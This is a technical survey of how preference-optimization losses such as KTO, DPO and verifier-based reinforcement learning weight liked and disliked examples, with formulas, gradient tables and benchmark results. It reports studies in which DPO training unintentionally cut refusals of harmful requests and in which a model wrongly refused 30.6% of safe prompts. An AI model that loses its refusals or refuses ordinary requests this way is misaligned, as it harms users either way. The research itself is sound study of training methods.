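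s = σ(β(r − z₀)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

A liked response adds w+ · (1 − s) to the loss and a disliked one adds w− · s, where w+ and w− are the paper's λ_D and λ_U. Training therefore pushes s up for liked responses and down for disliked ones. If the model raises the probability of liked responses bluntly, the reference point z₀ also rises and the loss does not fall.

The update multiplies the gradient of a response's log-probability by w+ · β · s(1 − s) if the response is liked and by −w− · β · s(1 − s) if it is disliked. The table uses the default β of 0.1 and weights of 1.

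| r − z₀ | s | Loss if liked | Loss if disliked | Size of push, relative to maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 18% |
| −10 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 79% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 79% |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 18% |

KTO thus weights examples by difficulty as well as by label. Focal loss reduces the weight of easy examples only, but KTO also reduces the weight of very hard ones, such as a liked response that the model has made much less probable. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against noise, since such a response may be mislabeled. They acknowledge that KTO could also ignore hard but necessary examples, and suggest a lower β and more epochs to counter this.

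Computing the reference point z₀ exactly would require sampling from the model, which is slow, so KTO estimates it. It pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt, averages r over these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. If z₀ rises during training, the balance between the two signals changes even though w+ and w− stay fixed. Suppose z₀ reaches 20 while liked responses have an r of 20 and disliked ones an r of −10. The liked responses then get the full push and the disliked ones get 18% of it, so equal weights have the same effect as a ratio of 5.5 to 1 in favor of liked responses.

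Something similar may have happened in *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), which used KTO to make a model less toxic in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. The KL divergence jumped during training, and the researchers suspected that this made the model favour positive examples and underfit negative ones. Supervised fine-tuning before KTO prevented the jump.

### What KTO takes from prospect theory

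The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory, which describes how people judge uncertain outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In their 1992 formula, with the median parameters they measured, a person values a gain of z at z^0.88 and a loss of z at −2.25 · z^0.88. Winning $100 has a value of about 58, and losing $100 has a value of about −130.

KTO keeps the reference point, the separate slopes for gains and losses, and the declining sensitivity as either gets larger. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power function with the logistic function because the original was numerically unstable.

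KTO sets w+ and w− to 1 by default, and the recommended range leans toward gains, although loss aversion would suggest making w− more than twice w+. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that producing good outputs matters more than avoiding bad ones on most benchmarks. In prospect theory, the loss-aversion factor of 2.25 applies to any outcome below the reference point, while in KTO the weight depends on the label, so a liked response keeps w+ even while its r is below z₀. The two weightings match only once training has moved every liked response above the reference point and every disliked one below it.

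### A cost threshold without calibrated probabilities

The weights have a clearer meaning when raters disagree. Suppose a share p of them like a response and the rest dislike it. Its expected loss is

w+ · p · (1 − s) + w− · (1 − p) · s

With z₀ held fixed, raising s lowers this loss whenever w+ · p > w− · (1 − p), or

p > w− / (w+ + w−)

This threshold has the same form as Elkan's. With equal weights, KTO promotes any response that most raters like, which Ethayarajh and colleagues proved for two competing responses. A response needs 43% approval when w+ = 1.33 and w− = 1, and 83% when w+ = 1 and w− = 5.

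The second prediction from classification, that weights distort probabilities by a known and reversible amount, does not hold for KTO. Weighted cross-entropy has its minimum at s = wp/(wp + 1 − p), which can be solved for p. KTO's expected loss is linear in s, so its minimum is at 0 or 1, and one can tell from that value only which side of the threshold p was on. Training rarely reaches either extreme, because the gradient shrinks as s approaches 0 or 1 and because runs are short. Even so, no choice of weights makes the loss pull s toward the true share of raters.

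Published experiments with KTO's weights measure win rates, task accuracy and toxicity, but not calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that DPO's objective makes a model overconfident in preferred responses, but does not extend the argument to KTO.

### The balancing rule

With n+ liked and n− disliked examples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that satisfy

1 ≤ (w+ · n+) / (w− · n−) ≤ 1.5

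With 1,000 liked and 10,000 disliked responses and w− = 1, the rule gives a w+ between 10 and 15. Inverse-frequency weighting gives 10, the bottom of that range. If the counts are reversed and w+ = 1, the rule gives a w− between 6.7 and 10, and inverse-frequency weighting again gives 10, now the top of the range. In both cases, the total weight on liked responses is 1 to 1.5 times the total weight on disliked responses.

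The range comes from experiments, not theory. On samples from three collections of human feedback, 4:3 worked best regardless of which label was rarer. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of model-written responses with synthetic ratings, 1:1 worked best. Ethayarajh and colleagues don't report the scores behind these results, so readers can't tell how much worse a different ratio would have performed.

The KTO paper's main test of imbalance started with equal numbers of liked and disliked responses. The researchers randomly discarded up to 90% of the liked ones and trained Llama-7B on the rest. When they discarded 90%, they used w− = 1 and w+ = 13.33, which restores the 4:3 ratio. This should work on average because, with a tenth of the approvals left, KTO promotes a response when 13.33 · 0.1 · p > 1 − p, so the threshold is again 43%.

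With GPT-4 as judge, the resulting model still beat one trained with DPO on all the data. This shows KTO can learn from very unbalanced labels, but the missing examples may still have made the model worse. KTO alone was already significantly better than DPO alone at this model size, so it could lose some quality and stay ahead.

### The sweep of w+

The most detailed published evidence on the ratio comes from Ethayarajh and colleagues, who fixed w− at 1 and varied w+. They trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, for one epoch on UltraFeedback. Each prompt contributed one liked and one disliked response, so w+ equals the ratio in the balancing rule. MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K school mathematics, HumanEval programming, and BBH difficult reasoning.

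| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 46.3 |
| KTO, w+ = 0.5 | 57.4 | 47.0 | 32.2 | 30.5 |
| KTO, w+ = 0.75 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 30.3 | 50.6 |
| KTO, w+ = 1 | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| KTO, w+ = 1.33 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 45.4 |
| KTO, w+ = 2 | 58.1 | 43.0 | 32.1 | 45.3 |

GSM8K and BBH scores peak at equal weights and fall unevenly on either side. MMLU barely changes, and HumanEval follows no clear pattern. The sweep therefore supports equal totals but not the lean toward liked responses. At w+ = 1.33, which is within the recommended range, BBH is 7.2 points lower than at w+ = 1. Averaged over the four tests, a mild lean toward disliked responses (47.8 at w+ = 0.75) scored slightly higher than a mild lean toward liked ones (47.2 at w+ = 1.33).

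These differences are small next to the likely noise. Every GSM8K score is a multiple of 0.5, which would fit a test of 200 questions. If so, the standard error is about 3.5 points, the scores at 0.75, 1 and 1.33 are indistinguishable, and only the drop at w+ = 2 is probably real. BBH requires an exact match, so a model can also lose points there by writing answers in an unexpected form.

A single epoch can't show whether the effect of the weights would fade with longer training, as Byrd and Lipton found in image classifiers. The best weights might also be different at a higher learning rate. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the learning rate affects KTO more than any other setting and now recommend starting at 5 × 10⁻⁶, but by default their experiments used DPO's learning rate, which at this scale is a tenth of that.

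The best ratio also depends on the rest of the loss. In a variant without a reference model, Ethayarajh and colleagues used w+ = 1.75, and changing it to 1.5 or 2 lowered GSM8K and BBH scores by several points. The shape of the loss mattered at least as much as the weights. Replacing 1 − s with −log s, which keeps the gradient large on examples the model gets badly wrong, lowered GSM8K by 11 points, about as much as doubling w+. Removing the logistic function reduced BBH to 6.1.

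*The Verification Horizon* (2026) applies KTO to separately labelled good and bad spans of a coding agent's work, and the weight on bad spans is one of two main settings. It also varies that weight in plain imitation, and the results show how much useful material a bad example can contain. Imitating the bad spans at full weight scored 41.8%, while halving their weight gave 35.1% and dropping them gave 37.2%. In imitation, however, a weight can only change how strongly the model copies a span and can't make the span less probable, whereas w− in KTO can.

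### Losing liked and disliked examples

*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) found that balanced weights did not fully compensate for imbalance, because it still mattered which label was scarce. A diffusion language model starts from masked text and fills in many positions in parallel, instead of writing from left to right. Its exact log-probabilities require too much computation, so the researchers adapted KTO to use an estimated lower bound.

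After training on the full set of about 13,500 labelled responses, LLaDA-8B-Instruct won 65.9% of comparisons against the original model. Other runs used fewer liked or disliked examples, with the weights set so that each kind had the same total weight (w+ · n+ = w− · n−). Removing examples of either kind hurt performance, but removing liked ones hurt it much more.

Jindal and colleagues connect this with Ethayarajh and colleagues' recommendation to weight gains more heavily. But that recommendation concerns how much weight an example should have, while Jindal and colleagues' finding concerns how much a model loses when the example is missing. Giving one good answer a weight of 10 does not show the model nine other good answers. It makes sense that liked examples are harder to replace, because a liked response shows the model what to write, while a disliked one rules out only one of very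 many bad responses.

Part of the difference may come from their version of the reference point, which is the average reward of the current batch. If most examples are disliked, this average stays close to the rewards of the disliked responses. Those responses then keep nearly their full effect on training, while the few liked responses move away from the average and lose some of theirs. So disliked responses could have more influence than liked ones even with balanced weights.

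*wd1* (2025) recommends weighting the positive and negative signals equally when training a diffusion language model with reinforcement learning. It does so for another reason: giving the positive signal more weight makes bad answers more probable when every sampled answer is bad, and giving the negative signal more weight makes the model unlearn good answers when every sampled answer is good.

### The opposite lean for toxicity

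Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that when avoiding harm matters most, as in preventing toxicity, giving disliked responses more total weight than liked ones (w+ · n+ < w− · n−) may work better. This is the classical cost-sensitive argument. A simple, direct test would be to train on the same data at several ratios and measure both toxicity and helpfulness, but nobody appears to have published one for KTO.

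Lim and colleagues worked on this problem but left both weights at 1. Each unsafe prompt in their data had a safe response marked as liked and a toxic one marked as disliked, while each safe prompt had only a liked response. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, liked examples outnumbered disliked ones by at least two to one, so they had more total weight in training. The share of unsafe prompts that drew a toxic response fell from 50.5% to 9.8% with supervised fine-tuning and to 8.7% with KTO added. The model wrongly refused 1.0% of safe prompts.

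Running KTO on the unsafe prompts alone lowered the ratio to 1:1. Toxicity was almost the same, at 8.4%, but wrongful refusals jumped to 30.6%. This jump probably came mainly from the lack of examples of ordinary answers to safe prompts, rather than from the change in ratio.

The toxicity measure leaves little room to detect an improvement. The model trained with both steps refused 99.6% of unsafe prompts, yet the classifier rated 8.7% of its responses to them as toxic. Most of the responses rated toxic must have been refusals, so giving disliked responses more weight could hardly have lowered the figure.

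*GuardPaint* (2026) took the opposite approach, weighting unsafe examples more heavily than safe ones in a system that repaints unsafe regions of generated images. Safe examples had a weight of 1, nudity 5 and violence 12. The model learned to fill the regions with uniform blue patches, and after some corrections it learned to smudge hands and feet. *GuardPaint* attributes this to several faults, including random noise in the reward about ten times as large as the difference between safe and unsafe images. A larger weight amplifies that noise along with the signal. The developers switched to another loss for binary labels but kept the same weights and never compared them with others, so the failure is weak evidence about the effect of weighting unsafe examples more heavily.

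Experiments with other losses suggest that any useful imbalance between the two weights is modest. *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs* (2025) tried weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 on a term that directly lowers the probability of toxic text. Safety was best near 0.4 and declined slightly on either side. *BSO* (2026) used a model with 0.5 billion parameters and gave extra weight to pairs in which a safe response beat an unsafe one. A small increase gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, but both collapsed at the largest settings. These weights can't be converted into a KTO ratio because the losses have different gradients.

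Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, pursue the same aim without class weights by replacing the average preference outcome with a risk measure that emphasizes the worst outcomes. They report better safety win rates with no significant loss in overall preference. Their method singles out responses that do badly against some opponents, whereas w− raises the penalty on every disliked response, dangerous or merely dull. They say it could also be applied to KTO, but their main experiments use a different preference loss.

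## DPO, whose single loss moves the two responses unequally

KTO lets the developer choose the ratio of w+ to w−, while DPO fixes it at one to one for each pair of responses. Even so, DPO usually lowers the probability of the rejected response much more than it raises that of the preferred one, and it often lowers both. Most proposed remedies weaken the negative signal or strengthen the positive one.

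### The loss and its shrinking factor

DPO uses the same log-ratio as KTO, r = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). If r+ is the value for the preferred response and r− the value for the rejected one, the margin is m = r+ − r−, and the loss on a pair is

L = −log σ(β · m)

The gradient, which Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives step by step, comes to

∇L = −c · (∇ log π(y+|x) − ∇ log π(y−|x)), where c = β · σ(−β · m)

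Both w+ and w− equal c, which shrinks as the margin m grows. Training starts with m = 0, so with the common β of 0.1, c starts at 0.05. It falls to 0.027 when the margin reaches 10 and to 0.005 when it reaches 30. For a pair with a margin of −30, which the model ranks incorrectly, c is 0.095. DPO therefore weights pairs by difficulty, as focal loss does. Unlike KTO, it keeps giving large weights to the pairs the model gets most wrong, including any that are mislabeled.

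The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected responses. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 20% and the rejected one 10%. Training could move them to 40% and 2%, or to 2% and 0.1%. The loss is the same in both cases because the preferred response is 20 times as likely as the rejected one, even though in the second case its probability falls to a tenth of what it was.

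### Equal pushes, unequal movement

Suppose a model can give only two responses to a prompt, the preferred one with probability 0.9 and the rejected one with probability 0.1. DPO raises the preferred response's logit and lowers the rejected response's logit by the same amount, here 0.5.

| Response | Probability before | Probability after | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.900 | 0.961 | +0.07 |
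| Rejected | 0.100 | 0.039 | −0.93 |

The margin grows by exactly 1, and 93% of that growth comes from the rejected response. This is because a response's log-probability changes by 1 − p for each unit of change in its own logit, and by minus the other response's probability for each unit of change in the other logit. The absolute values of these two sensitivities sum to 2(1 − p), which *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) also uses to compare tokens. The sum is 0.2 for the preferred response and 1.8 for the rejected one. The log-probability of a response that the model nearly always gives can barely rise, while that of an unlikely response can fall without limit. DPO's loss depends on log-probabilities, so making a rare rejected response even less likely keeps lowering the loss.

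### Likelihood displacement

A language model can give countless responses besides the preferred and rejected ones, so both can lose probability at once. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for training that reduces the loss while making the preferred responses less probable on average. They call the displacement benign if the probability goes to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

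Earlier explanations were limited model capacity, long responses or interference between training examples. Razin and colleagues removed the last two factors by training on a single prompt in each run, with one-token responses. The prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. The table shows the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
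|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | No (with a leading space), Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | No (other spellings), Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Yes (other spellings) |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Sure (other spellings), Maybe, No, Never |

The damage was worst when the two responses meant nearly the same thing. Razin and colleagues trace this to the geometry of the model's last layer, which scores each token by the inner product of a vector for the token and a vector for the context. A made-up example with two coordinates shows how it works. Let the token vectors be (−2, 1) for "No", (−3, 0) for "Never" and (2, 1) for "Yes", so that the first coordinate stands for agreement. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the context vector along the difference between them, which is (1, 1). The scores then change by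 −1 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +3 for "Yes". "No" has moved ahead of "Never" as intended, but "Yes" has gained most, because subtracting two negative words removed most of what made them negative. (Training also changes the token vectors themselves, which partly counteracts this.)

For longer responses, the similarity of the context vectors matters as well. Razin and colleagues add these up over all positions, giving H+ for the preferred response and H− for the rejected one, and define a similarity score:

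CHES = H+ · H− − H+ · H+

They then trained models on groups of 512 pairs whose scores differed from group to group. The preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, barely predicted these changes.

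In their most important experiment, Razin and colleagues tried to increase refusals in two models that already refused most harmful requests. For each unsafe prompt, the model wrote two responses. A judge model marked each as a refusal or not, refusals counted as preferred, and a reward model broke ties. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the training prompts, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on new prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the training mostly lowered one refusal relative to another, much like preferring "No" over "Never".

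Training only on pairs of two refusals reduced refusals, but so did training only on pairs with no refusals. Pairs of two refusals were therefore not the only cause. The experiment had no helpfulness data, so a trade-off between helpfulness and safety can't explain the drop.

Later work shows that displacement is common but not universal. *MaPPO* (2025) cites an argument by Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, that the fall is inevitable. If the preferred responses are typical samples from the reference model, their average r+ equals −KL(π_ref‖π), which can't be positive. That premise often fails, since people usually prefer a response because it is better than typical. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measured the average change in the log-probability of preferred responses for four models on two datasets. On Anthropic-HH, the change was −11.9 for Pythia-410M, −6.2 for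 Qwen1.5-7B and only −0.06 for LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, LLaMA-7B's preferred responses gained 1.1. Qwen1.5-7B and LLaMA-7B are both 7B models, so size alone doesn't determine the effect.

A drop of 11.9 means that a preferred response became about 150,000 times less probable. The factor is this large because it covers the whole response. Spread evenly over 100 tokens, the same drop would make each token about 11% less probable.

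### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, described a second mechanism, which depends on how unlikely the rejected response already is. In their simplest model, a step of size η that lowers response y changes its logit by −η(1 − p_y) and raises every other logit i by η · p_i. The most probable of the other responses therefore gets the largest boost. The table shows these changes for four possible responses and η = 1.

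| Response | Before | After lowering D | After lowering A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89.0% | 74.3% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Lowering D reduces its probability by less than one percentage point, but A's probability rises by nine points, mostly taken from B and C. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Lowering A, which was already likely, instead spreads the probability it loses over all the others. The example also reconciles two seemingly conflicting descriptions of negative updates. *SPS (2026)*, which found squeezing in reinforcement learning too, notes that a negative update barely affects a token of negligible probability. That is true of D's probability, but its log-probability falls by 1.7, compared with 0.07 for A when A is lowered.

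DPO needs a further explanation because it raises one response while lowering another. In the same simple model, when both responses follow the same context, the boosts to other logits cancel exactly and the preferred response always gains. Ren argues that real responses soon diverge. Once one continues with "I think" and the other with "I don't", their later tokens follow different contexts and the cancellation weakens. Ren tested this with random sequences from a vocabulary of 16 tokens. Training on positive sequences alone made the predictions flatter, while pairing them with negative ones made the predictions more peaked.

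In language models, Ren tracked the probability of a sequence made of the model's top choice at each position of the preferred response. This probability rose throughout DPO, while the probabilities of the preferred response, its paraphrases and even random text fell. Mouiche and Bahi measured the same pattern in Pythia-410M, where the log-probability of the top-choice sequence rose by 5.9 and that of the rejected responses fell by 26.4. Ren links this concentration of probability on the model's top choices to the repetitive loops that some models fall into after long DPO training.

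If squeezing is the main problem, rejected responses should be ones the model is likely to write, as in on-policy training. If similarity is the main problem, the two responses should differ clearly. The refusal experiment favours the second precaution, because the model had written both responses itself and displacement was still severe. It isn't a clean test, though, because the responses were fixed before training and the rejected ones became less likely as training went on.

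Neither mechanism has a close counterpart in the theory of class weights. With two classes, lowering the probability of one raises the other's by the same amount, and even with many classes, each training example has a correct label that the loss moves probability toward. DPO's loss constrains only the ratio between two responses, so probability taken from them can go to any other response. Classical results about decision thresholds might predict which of the two becomes more probable, but not how the probabilities of other responses change.

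Squeezing can occur without a neural network or language data. Ren and Sutherland found it in ordinary multiclass logistic regression, and Mouiche and Bahi reproduced it there. Both teams had to reverse the sign of the learning rate to produce it, because standard classifiers never train on examples that only identify a wrong answer.

### Changing the balance between the two responses

The oldest remedy adds an ordinary likelihood term on the preferred response, −a · log π(y+|x), to the loss. This makes w+ equal to c + a and leaves w− at c. With β = 0.1 and a = 0.05, the ratio starts at 2 to 1 and reaches 11 to 1 when c has shrunk to 0.005, so the model ends up mostly imitating the preferred responses. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that such a term stopped the drop in refusals. Removing uninformative pairs, by training on only the 5% with the lowest length-adjusted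 similarity scores, raised refusals by more. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell again with larger shares.

DPO-Positive, a method from 2024, applies the extra weight only when the preferred response is less probable than under the reference model. It subtracts k · max(0, −r+) from the margin. When the extra weight applies, the margin becomes (1 + k) · r+ − r−, so w+ is 1 + k times w−. Otherwise, the subtracted term is zero and the method is plain DPO.

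*SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) combines a likelihood term with a limit on the negative signal. Afanasyev and Iov argue that rejected responses contain much correct grammar and reasoning, so their loss has a penalty that grows as a rejected token's probability falls below about 0.29. They report better results than DPO on the chat benchmarks MT-Bench and Arena-Hard for three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters.

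Mouiche and Bahi's own method, Gate-DPO, reduces w− only for rejected responses that are already unlikely. It multiplies r− by a gate:

g = σ(50 · (s − 0.10))

where s is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. At s = 0.20 the gate is 0.99 and has almost no effect, but at s = 0.05 it is 0.08. It also strengthens the positive signal indirectly. Shrinking a negative r− makes the margin smaller, so the shared factor c stays large for longer.

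The table gives their results for Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH as changes in log-probability relative to the model before DPO. "Unrelated" responses are neither preferred nor rejected.

| Method | What it changes | Margin | Preferred | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Nothing | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| Extended fine-tuning | Imitates both responses before DPO | 8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| DPO-Shift | One scheduled weight on all rejected responses | 14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
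| IPO | Aims at a finite margin | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Ties rewards to fixed targets | 7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | Lower w− for unlikely rejected responses | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

IPO and Gate-DPO are the most useful comparison because they reach the same margin. IPO, which only stops widening the margin, already produces nearly all of the improvement for preferred responses. Gating improves them slightly more and protects unrelated responses much better. Displacement may therefore depend more on how far training goes than on the ratio of the weights.

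Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to extend fine-tuning by first training the model to imitate both responses, so that the rejected one is less unlikely when DPO begins. In Ren's tests, after four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the resulting model's answers 69% of the time and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. Mouiche and Bahi found no benefit to the probability of the preferred responses. These results are compatible, since a model can write better answers while the preferred responses in the dataset become less probable. There is still little evidence that Gate-DPO improves answers. It and its variants won between 52% and 69% of comparisons with their ungated versions, but on only 30 prompts, so chance could explain most of the individual results.

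### Weights on single tokens

A rejected response is rarely entirely wrong. A failed solution to a math problem may contain nine correct steps and one mistake, and DPO lowers the probability of all ten. Dutulescu and colleagues therefore give each rejected token its own weight. Before training, they compute the gradient that would make the token more probable and compare it with the gradient for the preferred response and with the average gradient for all preferred responses in the dataset. If the token's gradient points the same way as either of these, it gets a smaller weight, because lowering its probability would work against learning the preferred responses.

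GAW-PO's formula gives each token in a dispreferred response a weight between 0.27 and 0.73, with an average of 0.489. Tokens in preferred responses keep a weight of 1. GAW-PO therefore roughly halves w− overall and distributes the remaining weight selectively among the tokens in dispreferred responses.

Starting from the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, GAW-PO averaged 41.99 over 11 benchmarks and DPO averaged 41.02. This comparison is hard to interpret because GAW-PO used five times DPO's learning rate. A second experiment used the same rate for both and varied β. The two methods did about equally well at high values of β. DPO did best near β = 0.02 and lost almost all its ability at β = 0.002. GAW-PO had its best average, 47.82, at β = 0.002.

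At that setting, Dutulescu and colleagues also separated the two changes:

| Weights on rejected tokens, β = 0.002 | Average of 11 benchmarks | HumanEval+ (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by gradient | 47.82 | 75.35 |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.73 | 62.40 |
| Random, between 0 and 1 | 44.46 | 53.88 |

A single fixed weight thus prevented the collapse and gave most of the benefit. Choosing weights by gradient added about 2 points over a uniform weight, but more than half of that gain came from HumanEval+, and the lead is about 1 point without it. Computing the weights took 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for a full training run, although developers can reuse them for later runs on the same data. A uniform w− of about half of w+ would be a sensible first choice for most purposes.

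That success seems to contradict the poor result for DPO-Shift, which also applies one weight to every rejected response. The results may differ because Mouiche and Bahi measured log-probabilities in a small model, while Dutulescu and colleagues measured benchmark scores in a larger one at a much lower β. The weights may also have differed in size.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, use token weights against a different problem, wrong preference labels. They rank all the tokens in a batch by probability, and let F+ and F− be the ranks, from 0 to 1, of the preferred and rejected tokens at the same position. The weight at that position is

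w = 1.5 · exp(−0.3 · (F− − F+))

If the model assigns a much higher probability to the rejected token than to the preferred one, the label may be wrong, so PORT uses a smaller weight. This is the opposite of weighting by difficulty, and it partly offsets DPO's tendency to weight mislabeled pairs most heavily. PORT applies the same weight to both tokens, so it does not change the ratio of w+ to w−.

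Zhu and colleagues tested it by swapping the labels on 30% of the pairs in AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset. With GPT as judge, LLaMA2-7B won 67.6% of comparisons after PORT, 56.8% after DPO and 64.8% after SamS, a method that filters out doubtful pairs. For Qwen3-4B the figures were 53.6%, 46.3% and 53.8%, so SamS did about as well as PORT. On a safety dataset, raising the share of swapped labels from 20% to 40% reduced the rate of safe responses from 0.45 to 0.38 with DPO, but only from 0.56 to 0.53 with PORT.

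The theoretical case for PORT is weaker than these results. The theory calls for weights based on the size of each token's gradient and the chance that its label is wrong. The difference in ranks had a correlation of only 0.45 with the product of the two, so it explains about a fifth of the variation. PORT also pairs tokens by position, so it compares the twelfth token of one response with the twelfth token of the other even when the two are unrelated.

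### Calibrated preferences and overconfident text

DPO's loss can recover how divided raters are, which KTO's can't. If a share p of raters prefer response A to response B, the expected loss on the pair is

−p · log σ(β · m) − (1 − p) · log(1 − σ(β · m))

and it is lowest when σ(β · m) = p. In principle, then, the margin gives a calibrated estimate of the share of raters who prefer A.

If 70% of raters prefer A (p = 0.7) and β = 0.1, the best margin is log(0.7/0.3)/0.1, about 8.5, so the odds of A against B have to grow by a factor of about 4,800. A model that used to write both equally often would almost never write B, although 30% of raters prefer it. Real datasets often have only one label per pair, which makes p look like 1 and the best margin infinite. Afanasyev and Iov describe this as the reason for IPO, because when preferences look certain, DPO overfits and the KL penalty stops restraining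 it.

Squeezing raises the probability of the model's top choice at each token whether or not that choice is right, so it would add to the overconfidence that *Know When You're Wrong* attributes to DPO's objective. The rise of 5.9 in Pythia-410M's top-choice sequence fits this account, but it doesn't show how often the top choices were correct. Cal-DPO doesn't address the question either, because it calibrates the rewards implied by the log-ratios, not the model's confidence in its answers.

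Dividing the odds by a weight corrects a classifier's probabilities, but DPO has no equivalent correction because the change in each response's probability depends on the whole course of training. Dividing all the logits by the same number, a common remedy for overconfidence, flattens the distribution. But it keeps the tokens in the same order, so if training has moved "Yes" above "No", "Yes" stays there.

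## Learning from only correct or only incorrect answers

Unlike DPO, reinforcement learning with a verifier doesn't need pairs of responses, so developers can switch off either the positive or the negative signal. With w− = 0 the model learns only from its correct rollouts, and with w+ = 0 only from its wrong ones. For some models, learning from wrong answers alone worked about as well as learning from both. On average, either signal alone should push a model in the same direction, so it is hard to explain why the resulting models differ so much.

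### Dropping one of the two signals

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Each batch contained 1,024 problems, with 8 rollouts per problem. Correct rollouts received a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1. Positive-only training updated the model only on correct rollouts, and negative-only training only on wrong ones. They compared these methods with PPO and GRPO, which use both kinds of rollout.

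They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To reduce noise, they sampled n answers per problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged this estimate over the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 credits a model for any problem it can solve at all in 256 attempts, so it falls when a model loses variety. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in percent. AIME 2025 and AMC23 are two mathematics contests.

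| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 | AMC23, pass@1 | AMC23, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Positive only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Negative only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
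| w+ = 0.1, w− = 1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Negative-only training gained almost as much accuracy as GRPO and lost no coverage at 256 attempts. Positive-only training also raised accuracy, but on MATH the model did worse than the untrained one when given as few as four attempts. Entropy, which measures how spread out a model's next-token probabilities are, dropped quickly in the positive-only run and stayed near its starting level in the negative-only run. PPO and GRPO were in between.

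The contrast was starker with Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without a long stretch of "thinking" first. Zhu and colleagues trained it in its non-thinking mode. On MATH, negative-only training reached 94.0% at pass@1 and 98.0% at pass@64, against 93.9% and 98.2% for GRPO. Positive-only training brought no improvement. But the same model already scored 94.5% and 97.8% in its thinking mode, so training only had to bring out an existing ability. That is probably an easy case for negative-only training, which rules out bad answers and otherwise relies on what the model already knows.

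The comparison with GRPO changes the KL penalty as well as the training signal. PPO and GRPO had a small penalty (β = 0.001), while the one-sided runs had none because they did better without it. Negative-only training got noticeably worse after several hundred steps. The conference version of the paper by Zhu and colleagues adds a third model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and keeps the same conclusion.

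### What one update does to the next token

Zhu and colleagues explain the difference with the gradient at a single token. Let π_y be the probability of the token y that the model sampled, and π_v that of any other token v. In a correct answer, the update changes the logits by

- +π_y(1 − π_y) for the sampled token
- −π_y · π_v for every other token

and in a wrong answer both signs flip. The loss they actually trained with divides by the probability at sampling time. That removes the common factor π_y and leaves 1 − π_y and π_v, the same pattern as in the squeezing effect. A large step on three possible tokens shows the result:

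| Token | Before | Correct answer: raise the first | Wrong answer: lower the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (sampled) | 60% | 74.1% | 43.8% |
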